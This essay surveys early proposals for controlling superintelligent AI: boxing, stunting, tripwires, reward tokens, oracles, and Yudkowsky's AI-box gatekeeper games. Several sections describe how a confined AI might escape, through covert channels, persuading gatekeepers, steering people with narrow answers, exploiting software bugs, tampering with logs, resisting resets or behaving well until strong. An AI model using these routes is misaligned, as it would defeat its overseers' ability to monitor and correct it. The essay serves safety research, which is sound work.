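# Boxing and stunting: early ideas for controlling what AI can do, and how their predictions fared

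## The control problem and the early lists of answers to it

Capability control means preventing harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system by limiting what the system can do, regardless of its goals. One form is boxing, or confinement, in which the developer limits the channels through which the system can affect or learn about the outside world, such as its network connections, the machinery it can operate and the people it can talk to. Another is stunting, in which the developer limits the system's competence, for example by restricting its speed, memory, knowledge or skills. Motivation selection, by contrast, means preventing harm by shaping the system's goals.

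This vocabulary became standard in the early 2010s, in a small literature on superintelligence, a hypothetical machine intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Its contributors listed ways to control such a machine, although none existed on which to test them. They also made some predictions about how well the methods would work.

### The control problem

The control problem arises when a developer wants to use a system that may become more capable than the people overseeing it and may not share their aims. Its best-known treatment is in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it from the principal-agent problem, a familiar one in economics. The legal philosopher John Danaher, summarising the chapter for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, explained the principal-agent problem with house-hunting. A buyer with no time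 to view houses hires an agent, who can lie about how many he looked at, has little reason to haggle hard, and won't have to live in the house. Shareholders have the same problem with managers, and their remedies are to pay managers in company stock and set up oversight.

Bostrom describes two principal-agent problems in an AI project. The sponsors first have to get the engineers to serve the sponsors' interests, which may be difficult but isn't new. The engineers then have to get the machine to serve their own interests. The usual remedies seem less reliable for this second problem, because oversight requires an overseer who can tell good work from bad, and payment requires an agent that wants what the principal can offer.

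*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, 2015) gathered the arguments for expecting a machine's aims to differ from human ones. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. Such a system could do great damage to people even if it were merely indifferent to them, because extra resources and continued existence help with almost any goal, and people might be in the way as it pursued them. Well-meaning programmers could still build a harmful machine. If they instructed it to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it might alter people's brains so that they wanted only what was easy to supply.

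A machine does not have to be a full superintelligence to pose this problem. One that thought twice as fast as a person could, other things equal, beat that person at any intellectual task with a time limit, and one that could copy itself might gain economic and political power through numbers alone. It was unclear how long overseers would have to respond. Sotala and Yampolskiy distinguish a soft takeoff, in which AI outgrows humans slowly enough for people to keep correcting it, from a hard takeoff, in which a system takes effective control of the world within a few years or less. A temporary restraint is much more useful in a soft takeoff, because people can use the extra time.

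Bostrom thought developers could not rely on watching a system and stepping in if it went wrong, because a weak system with bad goals would have reason to behave well until it was strong. Developers would also need safeguards in place before the system became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be too powerful to constrain.

Some readers thought the concern about control was overdone. Nicholas Agar, in *Don't worry about superintelligence*, accepted that the threat was not zero, but thought it rational to proceed on the assumption that people will solve the control problem. He objected to letting fear of very improbable outcomes delay the benefits of AI. *Superintelligence 13*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, collects blunter replies. The reviewer Brian Clegg wanted more thought about ways to cut the power manually, at the power station if necessary. Kevin Kelly,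 a technology writer, called control an engineering problem and said that people will change an AI's algorithms if they dislike its decisions.

Kelly's answer assumes that engineers will still be able to switch a system off and rewrite it as it grows more capable, which is the point in dispute. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the mathematician I. J. Good had warned that a superhuman machine might find ways to stop people from resetting it, including social manipulation.

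### Three lists of answers

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined whether anyone could safely run an oracle, an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They sorted the methods for controlling one into capability control, motivational control, and checks and balances. Capability control could be physical, restricting what the machine can reach and operate, or epistemic, restricting what it can know or learn.

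Motivational control means giving the machine goals that make it safe to have around. The three worried that a reasonable-sounding goal could easily go wrong. In one of their examples, which Sotala and Yampolskiy repeat, a machine follows the rule that killing someone painlessly is not a crime if the person would die within a microsecond anyway and some other good comes of it. The rule seems harmless, but it would become dangerous if the machine redefined its units of time.

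Checks and balances are ways of catching a machine that deceives its operators or behaves dangerously. The operators can mix questions they already know the answers to in with the real ones, leave "honey-pots" (resources of great value to the machine) in places where it must not go, or put one problem to several different AIs and treat inconsistent answers as a sign of possible deception. The three authors also considered stacking virtual worlds inside one another, so that a machine that broke out of one would only land in the next, but concluded that the idea was not very promising. They noted that even the instruction to take no action beyond answering is tricky to define.

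Sotala and Yampolskiy survey a much wider range of ideas, which they divide into societal proposals, external constraints and internal constraints. Their survey first circulated as a report in 2013 and was published as a journal article in 2015. They say in a footnote that Bostrom's book came out too late for them to take it properly into account, so where the two lists differ, neither is a response to the other.

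Societal proposals concern what people and institutions do about AI in general. Some writers would do nothing, because they think AGI is far off or harmless. Others would integrate AIs into society, so that law, trade and shared values keep them peaceful. Regulation would put research under review boards or treaties, or direct money towards safety work. Enhancement would improve human abilities so that people could keep up with machines. Relinquishment would mean abandoning the technology altogether.

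External constraints are restrictions that people impose on an AI from outside to limit the damage it can do. Confinement is the main one, and the survey lists several versions of it:

- Safe questions are questions that a human could in principle answer without a superintelligence, such as which of two candidate cancer treatments to pursue first.
- Virtual worlds are simulated environments in which people can watch an AI before they let it affect the real one.
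- Resetting means altering or wiping the AI's memory, for instance after each job.
- Checks and balances are the tests and traps from the 2012 paper.

The other external constraint is enforcement, in which AIs guard other AIs. They might form a chain, with each AI checking one slightly more capable than itself, or a community of rough equals that police one another.

Internal constraints are features of the AI's own design. The first is the oracle. Top-down designs implement a stated ethical theory or a method for learning human values. Bottom-up designs try to produce moral behaviour through evolution, reward or similarity to the human mind, and hybrids combine the two. An "AGI Nanny" would be a somewhat superhuman AI that watches the Earth for dangers, including more advanced AI, until people are ready to build something better. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a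 system will keep its goals when it modifies itself. Motivational weaknesses, such as goals that are easy to satisfy or a strong preference for the near term, make an AI easier to control from outside, though they don't make its values any safer.

The ninth chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a tidier scheme, which divides the methods into capability control and motivation selection. Capability control includes boxing, incentive methods, stunting and tripwires. Boxing, in Bostrom's words, places the system in "an environment in which it is unable to cause harm". Danaher's IEET summary describes two varieties of boxing. Physical containment seals the machine in and leaves it few means of acting. Informational containment restricts what flows in and out, at the extreme to typed questions and yes-or-no replies.

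Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that good behaviour serves its goals, whatever they are. Society does something similar to people with punishment and reputation. In Bostrom's most detailed scheme, the system wants cryptographic reward tokens, which are sequences of numbers that the developers create beforehand, store securely, and destroy if the system tries to take them. The first token gives the system 99 per cent of the most utility it can ever have, where utility measures how far it gets what it wants. The second gives 99 per cent of what is left, and so on.

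The next token is worth 99 per cent of the utility still open to the system, and all the later tokens together are worth only 1 per cent. If cooperating carries less than a 1 per cent risk of losing the next token, and defecting at least a 2 per cent risk, then a system that defects loses, in expectation, more than 0.99 per cent of the remaining utility. A system that keeps cooperating at the same odds can already expect nearly all of the 1 per cent that comes from later tokens, so a long-term plot could gain it almost nothing. Bostrom still worried that the system might distrust the humans who administer the tokens, or fear that someone else would replace them, and take dangerous precautions. He also worried that the humans might be unable to tell whether its work was any good.

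Stunting can mean running an AI on slow hardware, giving it little memory or restricting its data, for example to facts about peptide chemistry. Tripwires detect a breach or a warning sign and shut the project down. They can respond to behaviour, such as an attempt to send a radio signal; to ability, such as a sudden jump in some skill; or to content, such as a change in how the system represents its final goals.

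Danaher's companion post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) sets out four methods of motivation selection. Direct specification means writing the desired rules or values into the machine. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are the usual example. They are also the usual warning, because a robot that must not allow humans to come to harm through inaction might put everyone into an artificial coma. Domesticity gives the machine goals that keep it to a small scale and a narrow context. Indirect normativity gives it a procedure for working out its own standards, perhaps by asking what people would want after long and careful thought. Augmentation starts with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, most obviously a human one, and raises its intelligence.

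### Where the lists disagree

All three lists separate limits on a system from the shaping of its goals, at least roughly. They differ over where particular methods belong.

| Method | Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) | Sotala and Yampolskiy (2013 report, 2015 article) | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stunting | No heading of its own | No heading of its own; pieces appear in all three categories | A capability control method |
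| Denying the system information | Epistemic capability control | Part of confinement, an external constraint | Partly boxing, partly stunting |
| Oracle | The kind of system the whole paper is about | An internal constraint | An example of domesticity, under motivation selection |
| Tests, traps and alarms | Checks and balances, a category of its own | Part of confinement | Tripwires, under capability control |
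| Making cooperation pay | High discount rates, among the ideas discussed | Motivational weaknesses, an internal constraint | Incentive methods, under capability control |
| Laws, treaties and research policy | No category | Societal proposals | No category in the chapter's scheme |

The survey includes many forms of stunting but puts them in different categories. Restrictions on computer hardware appear among the societal proposals, memory wipes under confinement, and limits on the speed of self-improvement among the internal constraints. Bostrom grouped such limits under one name, which made it possible to consider a system's competence separately from its surroundings.

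Limits on information are harder to classify as boxing or stunting. Cutting the network cable is boxing because it closes a channel, while keeping a system ignorant of everything but chemistry is stunting because it limits what the system knows. But a developer may limit a system's knowledge by cutting the cable, and Danaher notes this overlap in his IEET summary.

Both the 2015 survey and Bostrom's chapter class the oracle as an internal control, one that works through the system's design. They seem right to, even though an oracle resembles a boxed system and operators probably would keep it in a box. An oracle's design leads it to do nothing but answer questions, whereas an ordinary agent in a box might answer questions only because it has no other outlet, and would do much more if it could.

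The survey has the stronger case on incentives. Danaher found Bostrom's category of incentive methods confusing because it seemed to overlap with motivation selection, and the token scheme supports his view. The scheme works only if the developer first builds a machine that wants tokens, which is a choice about the machine's goals. Other incentive methods, such as placing the machine among rivals who punish defection, leave its goals alone, so some methods do belong in the category.

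Only the survey has a place for laws and treaties. A sound method of confinement can do little good if other laboratories don't use it. The notes in *Superintelligence 13* raise a similar objection, that boxing, stunting and tripwires stall a superintelligence and may let a less careful developer's unconstrained system overtake it.

### Two predictions

Sotala and Yampolskiy begin their discussion of external constraints with two expectations that recurred throughout this literature. Both are specific enough to test against later events.

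The confinement prediction is that *confinement buys time against weaker systems but fails against far stronger ones*. Sotala and Yampolskiy described the second half as close to a consensus, and called external constraints useless against a true superintelligence. If the prediction is right, boxes should mostly hold while systems are less capable than their overseers, and breaches should become more common or more serious as capability rises and the boxes stay about as strict. It would count against the prediction if much stronger systems kept failing to escape carefully built boxes while still doing useful work, or if weak systems escaped just as often as strong ones. A breach through an opening left by mistake is weaker evidence than a breach of a boundary that competent people had tested. Systems short of superintelligence can show only a trend, not whether confinement fails completely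 against superintelligence.

The erosion prediction is that *owners will loosen confinement because free systems are worth more*. This is a claim about people, so testing it doesn't require a superintelligence. For it to be right, owners must widen what their systems can reach, and the value of a freer system, in profit or advantage over rivals, must be a main reason. Owners who kept capable systems tightly confined for years at real commercial cost would count against it. So, to a lesser degree, would owners who opened the box only after good evidence that the system's motives were safe. The prediction does not require every owner to loosen confinement. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that confinement could solve the general problem only if every successful AGI project adopted it, at least until someone had built a safe AGI, so a few owners who abandoned it might be enough to make it fail.

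## Boxing: limiting a system's access, and why strong systems were expected to defeat it

A box is a set of restrictions that a developer can adopt separately, each of which makes the system less useful. Early writers mostly agreed on what the restrictions would be, but they disagreed about whether any box could contain a machine smarter than its builders, and about whether a box that would eventually fail was still worth having.

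### The parts of a box

The most obvious part is physical isolation. The developer puts the computer in a sealed room with no network connection. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper to *Thinking Inside the Box*, describes a much more extreme version, with a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) inside a concrete bunker, high explosives around the cage and a gatekeeper willing to set them off. Isolation stops the system from reaching other computers, copying itself onto them or recruiting outside help. But staff have to carry data in and out by hand, and the system can't look anything up or use online services. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, point out that developers may also open the box accidentally by adding connections to get round a technical problem.

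Even a careful developer may leave covert channels. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy uses the term for channels that the designers did not anticipate and that nobody meant to carry information. Any part of the machine might serve as one if the system can change how that part behaves and someone outside can observe the result. Designers can close the covert channels they think of, but a system that is better at finding them may find others.

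A boxed system would also have no manipulators, such as robot arms, vehicles or laboratory equipment. The worry is that a system with some machinery could use it to build more, until it had its own manufacturing base. Without manipulators, the system can't do manual work, and people must carry out every physical step it recommends, which is slow but gives them a chance to refuse. The companion paper recommends crude barriers over clever ones, because a very intelligent system might defeat an elaborate electronic lock but couldn't break down a wall without limbs.

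Resetting a system after each answer makes it hard for a plan to develop over many conversations and stops the system from learning about its operators. But the system also loses useful knowledge, so the operators must explain every problem from the beginning, and work that depends on months of accumulated understanding becomes very difficult. Its earlier answers also remain in the operators' files and memories, and later questions may contain traces of them. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that people who have come to rely on a system may find it impossible to reset.

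A system in a virtual world can act on simulated objects instead of real ones. The philosopher David Chalmers used the phrase "leakproof singularity" for raising AI in simulated environments from which nothing could reach us. But the system can solve only the problems that its world contains. If people want it to cure a real disease, they must simulate the relevant biology accurately. Accurate simulation takes a great deal of computing power, and the more closely a simulation copies our world, the more the system can learn from it about us.

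Operators can restrict what goes into the box as well as what comes out. A system that didn't know humans existed would be less likely to try manipulating them, but Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that it would also be useful for far fewer tasks. The companion paper ranks withholding information among the less useful measures. A superintelligence could infer a great deal from the wording of a question, and its operators couldn't tell how much unless they were as good at inference as the machine. Language models lack this protection because developers train them mostly on human writing.

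### How much a restricted answer can carry

Of all the parts of a box, limits on output have the effect that is easiest to calculate. The companion paper suggests allowing a system to reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". According to information theory, an answer chosen from N possible answers carries at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives.

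| Form of answer | Number of possible answers | Most that one answer can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| A probability to three decimal places | about 1,000 | about 10 bits |
| A reply of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000⁵⁰⁰ | about 8,300 bits |

A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model produces text. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, each one carries up to 16.6 bits, so an ordinary reply of 500 tokens can carry about 8,300 bits. That is more than five times the capacity of a thousand three-way answers, which can carry about 1,585 bits in total, enough to spell out some 200 characters of plain text. Both totals are upper limits. Most strings of tokens are gibberish, so a system that hid a message in readable prose would have less room than the table implies.

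The restriction is very effective against bulk transfer. A system would need about 5 million three-way answers to get a one-megabyte program (8 million bits) out of the box by encoding it in those answers. At one question a minute, day and night, that would take more than nine years. With 500-token replies, it would need fewer than a thousand. Narrow output also slows down social engineering (manipulating people into doing something they shouldn't), because the system can't chat, flatter or plead.

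Limiting a system to three possible answers removes nearly everything that makes an intelligent adviser worth consulting. The system can endorse one of the user's own ideas, but it can't suggest a new one or give a proof, a design or a reason. Babcock and colleagues thought that restricting a system to a few multiple-choice questions would be effective against persuasion, but would severely reduce its usefulness and make it much harder to develop and study.

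A narrow channel also doesn't prevent the system from steering people. Bits measure how many alternatives an answer can distinguish, not how much depends on the choice. If a health ministry asks whether a new vaccine is safe for the whole population, a false "yes" carries one or two bits and could do enormous harm. A series of answers can steer people further. Ten yes-or-no answers can single out one of 1,024 possible research programmes, and if people follow the advice each time, the system has in effect chosen the programme. The companion paper concedes this point about content. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe how an oracle might steer people without any wish to escape. Because extra computing power would help it answer more accurately, it might bias its answers towards whatever got it more.

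### Safe questions

If open conversation with a system is too dangerous but a silent system is useless, the developer has to allow limited communication. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) set out to formalise the problem Chalmers had raised and proposed a protocol for more secure confinement. It grades communication with the system by security level, from unrestricted to none. He recommended an intermediate level at which people ask only safe questions, which are those a human could in principle answer without the system's help.

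In the example of two candidate cancer treatments, he reasoned that the researcher could have found the better one without help, so the machine's recommendation of which to pursue first only helps the researcher reach the same result sooner. This rule excludes answers that nobody can evaluate, such as a design that works for reasons its users don't understand and might contain a hidden flaw. It also excludes discoveries that only a superintelligence could make, which for many people would be the point of building one. The remaining benefit is time saved, which could still be considerable in a field with hundreds of candidate drugs.

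The claim that the outcome stays the same seems too strong. If the machine recommends the worse treatment first, patients may die while researchers find out. If that treatment works well enough, the researchers may never go back to the other. The outcome is unchanged only if people would have done the work themselves, and would still do it after getting an answer they like.

A second advantage of safe questions is that people can check the answers. The companion paper suggests letting the system answer first and then verifying a random selection, perhaps a thousand, so that it can't know in advance which answers matter. If all thousand are true, the operators can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of its answers are false. This is good evidence of ordinary reliability, but much weaker evidence against a system that lies only on important occasions, because a system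 that lied once in every 10,000 answers would pass the test about nine times in ten.

### Outthinking the guards

Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, was an early advocate of confining superhuman machines, which he expected fairly soon. He argued that people could confine them, examine their results and use those results safely. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge replied in *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and asked readers to imagine themselves locked at home, with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way to escape over a period of years, as measured by the prisoner's clock.

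At that ratio the prisoner gets a year of thought in about 32 seconds of the masters' time, and more than 19,000 years in a week. The prisoner could work through every option several times before the masters had much chance to notice that something was wrong, let alone discuss it.

But the speed advantage applies only to the prisoner's thinking. If the prisoner tries a trick on a guard who takes an hour to respond, the prisoner waits 114 years to learn whether it worked. Masters who examine each message and let out only one a day control the pace of the exchange. They can also switch the machine off while they think, which the masters in Vinge's story apparently don't do. And extra time helps only if there is a way out. Vinge made part of this argument himself. He distinguished a human-level mind running very fast, which he called "weak superhumanity", from a mind of a profoundly different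 quality, and he doubted that a thousand years of a dog's experience would add up to any human insight.

He did not mean that to be reassuring, since he thought the second kind of mind was the better guide to what was coming. Still, his argument is more convincing against guards who try to supervise a fast system while it is running than against guards who run it briefly, stop it, and read its output at their own speed.

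### Persuading the gatekeeper

A system can escape its box if it can persuade the person guarding it to let it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the 1990s, summarized the problem as "Humans are not secure." People often replied that they could just keep saying no, so in 2002 he devised a role-playing game to test them.

Two people meet in a private text chat, one playing the AI and the other a gatekeeper who alone can release it. They talk for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hasn't released the AI by the end, the AI player pays the gatekeeper a small sum. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean that July, with $20 at stake. Both gatekeepers had been confident that they would refuse, but they released the AI.

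He described three more games in a later post, *Shut up and do the impossible!* People had started offering him stakes of thousands of dollars, and he accepted after checking that they could afford to lose the money. He won the first game and lost the next two, which brought his overall record to three wins in five games. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

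After the second game he wrote down rules, some of which make the game harder for the AI than a real escape would be. The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI deliberately, so tricking them into typing the wrong words doesn't count. Other rules help the AI. The gatekeeper must keep talking, may not consult friends, and has to accept the AI player's word on the results of any test within the story. For example, if the AI player says it has handed over a cure for cancer, the gatekeeper must treat that as true in the game.

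The rules forbid both players to reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree, so nobody outside the games knows what they said. Yudkowsky thought that if he published a winning argument, people would say it wouldn't have worked on them and would go on believing that they couldn't be persuaded. His reason is understandable, but it leaves readers unable to judge whether the winning arguments would work in a real laboratory or only in a game. He did hint that he used no special trick and "just did it the hard way".

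Other people got similar results. Yudkowsky and another player, Justin Corwin, each persuaded gatekeepers often but not always, according to *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In 2013 a player with the pseudonym Tuxedage claimed two victories in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* and said winning was much easier than most people assume. Tuxedage also found Yudkowsky's rules lacking and altered them, so the results of the different games can't simply be added together.

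Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and that seems right. They refute the claim that no one who had firmly decided to refuse could be persuaded by text alone, since one honest counterexample is enough, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often it would happen. Even if the five games were a random sample, which they weren't, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. The two losses came when the stakes were high, and a gatekeeper guarding a real and dangerous machine would have far more at stake than a few thousand dollars. But the AI player was only human, and later experiments with actual AI systems are better evidence of how persuasive an AI can be.

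If one gatekeeper is the weak point, an obvious remedy is to have several. Yudkowsky listed committees of gatekeepers among the variants that others might try. Babcock and colleagues thought developers shouldn't let an untrusted system hold two-way conversations at all above some level of intelligence, and should be very careful even with its log files above some higher level.

### What watching gives away

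Chalmers raised a more basic difficulty in 2010. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he argued that a system is useful or interesting to people only if it affects them. They must at least be able to observe it, and observing it lets some information out of the box to affect them. People could learn nothing from a system in a box that let nothing out, so there would be no point in building it.

This is a sound argument against the perfectly sealed box, but it doesn't show that every useful box will fail, because a leak can be as small as one bit, such as whether a simulated world is still running. To escape using that bit, the system would have to know or guess that someone was watching, understand people well enough to predict what would move them, and be watched by someone with the power to release it. Chalmers thought that a system far beyond human intelligence would manage all of this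 and would almost certainly get out if it wanted to. He also thought that virtual worlds were sensible for the first generations of AI, when people could expect to observe the systems for a while without losing control of them.

Developers therefore face the same trade-off here as with restricted output. The more they want to learn from a system, the more of its behaviour they must look at, and the more opportunities it has to influence them.

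### The argument from computability

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) used the theory of what computers can and cannot calculate to try to settle whether a superintelligence can be contained. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2021. Their argument uses the idea of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. They assume that a superintelligence would contain a program that includes every program such a machine can run, on input that might be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require simulating the superintelligence's program to find out what it would do, which they conclude is infeasible in theory as well as in practice.

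Results of this type usually rest on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. No checker can answer this correctly for every program. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

No procedure can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether running the program would do harm, because such a procedure could also solve the halting problem, which is unsolvable. Suppose we add a harmful instruction to the end of any harmless program. The new program does harm exactly when the original program finishes, so a perfect test for harm would also determine whether the original program finishes.

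That conclusion is correct, but it concerns all programs at once, and a developer who builds a box needs to check only one system. The theorem rules out a single method that works on every program, but mathematicians often prove facts about particular programs. For example, a program that prints a greeting and stops will clearly stop. A cautious developer can also refuse to run anything that the available methods fail to clear. The developer would lose the use of some harmless programs but wouldn't need a perfect checker.

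More importantly, a box doesn't depend on predicting what the program inside will do. An operator who cuts the power after an hour doesn't need to analyse the program to know that it will stop. If a system can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", the operator knows every possible output in advance. But the operator still doesn't know whether acting on a "yes" will turn out well. The difficulty that Alfonseca and colleagues describe remains in that case, because the consequences depend on the whole state of the world.

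Real computers also have finite memory. A machine with finite memory and no outside input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so in principle someone could find out whether it halts by watching it for long enough. This is hopeless in practice because even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. So the practical half of Alfonseca and colleagues' claim is more persuasive than the theoretical half. Predicting a superintelligence by simulation would require a machine about as powerful as the superintelligence and a very good model of the world.

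The argument is also no reason to prefer motivation selection to boxing. If no procedure can recognise harmful behaviour in every possible program, none can certify good behaviour in every possible program either. Developers trying to build a machine with safe goals will have to prove properties of a particular design, just as the builders of a box would.

### The case for imperfect boxes

Although Sotala and Yampolskiy were pessimistic about superintelligence, they put confinement on their short list of the most promising approaches for the medium term, calling it "a first line of defense". They had in mind a research project that produced AGI unexpectedly. Such a project might have spent very little on security, but its system might also be limited enough for a simple box to hold it. If confinement software were cheap, easy to use and available off the shelf, the project would be more likely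 to have it running when the AGI appeared.

They worried that the same software would give people a false sense of security. A team with an elementary box might feel that it had done its duty and neglect everything else. They also expected a box added to a finished system to be much less reliable than one planned for in the system's design. Even then, they thought it risky to rely on confinement alone, so they recommended the work with some caution.

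The companion paper on oracles makes a different case for boxing. It argues that a good physical box leaves social engineering as the only way out, and that closing the many physical routes is a definite gain even if that one stays open. The paper also argues that people with very different politics could agree that a safe oracle is a machine that stays in its box and answers questions accurately, even though they could never agree on the values of a machine that acts freely in the world. This is persuasive about the design goal, but people who agree on what an accurate answer is may still disagree strongly about which questions to ask.

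Babcock and colleagues began with a much less capable system than Vinge's prisoner, one that a developer trains to get high scores in an old video game. Players have found programming errors in such games that let them reach scores nobody intended, and the system would treat these errors as part of the game. If exploiting one error raised its score enormously, it might go on to exploit another in the software that runs the game, and so reach the computer underneath without any hostile purpose. The example is useful because it requires only ordinary software, which contains mistakes, and a system that is worth running because it's good at finding ways to score. It doesn't depend on superintelligence or persuasion.

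Developers test such systems to find out how capable they are and what they are trying to do, but a sufficiently capable system could make the test itself dangerous. The three authors use "container" to mean the software and hardware that let developers run the test despite this danger. Besides preventing escape, a container must keep the system from altering the logs and debugging information used to judge it, and it must have tripwires that the system can't remove or inspect closely. Developers should also be able to repeat a run exactly, restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and keep simultaneous experiments from communicating. Disconnecting the network helps very little with most of these requirements, and the three authors knew of no existing software that met them all.

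They sorted containment by its cost to the developer:

- Light containment costs about as much as adopting a software library.
- Medium containment noticeably slows the system down or makes it harder to develop.
- Heavy containment severely reduces the system's performance or usefulness, or makes development much more difficult.

Earlier work had focused on heavy containment, including the multiple-choice box. Babcock and colleagues thought heavy containment was a useful standard for judging other methods, but too burdensome for competing projects. They considered light containment sufficient for the AI research of 2016, and the only kind people were likely to adopt. They doubted that it would be enough for a system that had shown it could improve itself.

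A weaker box can protect more projects than a stronger one if it is less burdensome to use. Suppose a heavy box works nine times in ten, but only a tenth of projects will put up with it, while a light box works half the time and four-fifths of projects will use it. The heavy box then protects 9 per cent of projects and the light one protects 40 per cent. The light box loses this advantage if the systems are so strong that it never works, or if one failure anywhere is enough for catastrophe. Pessimists expected roughly these two conditions to hold for a superintelligence. Much of the disagreement about boxing is therefore about which systems a box is meant to contain.

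Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy proposed strengthening cheap containment by layering it, so that a system that broke through one barrier would meet another, with alarms between barriers to alert people. Their 2017 follow-up offered guidelines for building containment software for programs of all levels of intelligence, with protection against leaks, social engineering and attacks from inside the container. Turchin (2021) proposed several levels of defence, modelled on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants. He regarded confinement as a poor solution by itself, but thought it could stop some treacherous AIs as an additional measure.

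Multiple barriers help most when they fail for unrelated reasons. If each of three barriers has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a thousand attempts on average. Independence is often a reasonable assumption in a power plant. It is less reasonable for barriers around an intelligent system, because the skill that gets the system through the first may also get it through the others. In the worst case, the chance that all three fail stays at 10 per cent. Developers can reduce this risk by making the barriers very different, for example by combining software restrictions with a physical switch and a committee of people who never talk to the system.

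Researchers also disagreed about whether more research on boxes would help. The companion paper said that people probably already knew how to do capability control, and that motivational control had more room for improvement. Babcock and colleagues saw containment as a great opportunity for research, partly because security software takes years to mature. They have the stronger case, because although walls and explosives are well understood, a developer who wants to study a system must run it on computers full of software, where existing protections had known weaknesses.

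How strict a box should be depends on how capable the system is, but developers may learn that only by testing the system inside the box. Babcock and colleagues therefore wanted containers that would stay secure around a system "significantly more intelligent than anticipated". Developers would have to accept more inconvenience than the system seems to require, before anyone can show that it's necessary.

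## Stunting: limiting a system's competence

A more capable system needs a stricter box, so a developer may prefer to limit the system's capability. Bostrom suggested running the system on slow hardware, giving it little memory or restricting its data. Nobody could test the idea on a superintelligence, but by 2025 researchers were training language models without particular kinds of knowledge and measuring what the models could still do.

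### Too stunted or not stunted enough

Bostrom thought it would be hard to stunt a system by the right amount. In Danaher's account for the IEET, too much stunting produces another piece of dumb software, while too little leaves a system that can overcome its disabilities. The notes in *Superintelligence 13* describe the danger as a system that can improve itself until nobody controls it. For instance, a system with slow hardware and a talent for programming might make its own software efficient enough to compensate.

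The dilemma is most serious if competence is a single quantity, because then every reduction in danger also reduces usefulness. If a system's skills are partly separate, a developer might remove a dangerous one and keep the rest. One member of the reading group proposed a list of forbidden subjects, including weapons, computers, chip design, programming languages and genetics, and thought a system ignorant of them all could still be an excellent service robot. Another replied that understanding structure is probably part of general intelligence, so the system might improve itself in its own memory without ever having seen code.

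Bostrom's other objection is that restricting a system's data may not limit what it knows, because a strong mind may infer a lot from a little. A dataset that looks narrow to its makers may contain facts they didn't notice, or bear on other fields in ways nobody has worked out. For example, a file of chemical measurements might include dates, units and instrument names, from which an acute reader would learn something about the people who took the measurements. Bostrom also thought that such a mind might discover a great deal by reasoning alone.

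### Artificial stupidity

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed building an AGI that was no more capable than an average person at anything. They call an AI artificially stupid at a task when its developers deliberately limit it to match a human's ability. Game designers already did something similar with computer-controlled gunmen, who have perfect aim, by making their first shot miss to give the player a chance.

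They collected estimates of what the brain can do and suggested limits for a machine:

| Ability | Human estimate | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits | About 10⁷ bits, and never more than 10 gigabytes |
| Working memory | About seven items | Two or three pointers to items in long-term memory |
| Seeing | Up to a tenth of a second for a complex image | A delay that depends on the image's size and complexity |
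| Choosing | Slower when the options are more uncertain | The same relationship |
| Computing | At most 10¹⁷ operations a second | Fewer operations, combined with limits on how the system works |

The estimates of human long-term memory differ by a factor of 100,000, which is too wide a range to set a precise limit. Trazzi and Yampolskiy chose a figure far below the whole range because a machine might store information much more efficiently than a brain. They considered anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe, since the system could then store a copy of Wikipedia.

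Storage is a poor measure of competence. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports training research models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned. At two bytes each, the parameters take up about 14 gigabytes, well over the storage limit. Yet the paper describes these models as weaker than other freely available models of similar size, and they are clearly not AGI.

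Limits on hardware also mainly slow a system's thinking, and a slow system might still think much better than a person. Trazzi and Yampolskiy therefore wanted to add human biases to a system's software. A system with the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate the time and effort a project needs, would fail to plan a takeover properly. One that overestimated how many people were watching it would behave the same with or without supervision. One that could see only an object's usual use wouldn't think of hacking it.

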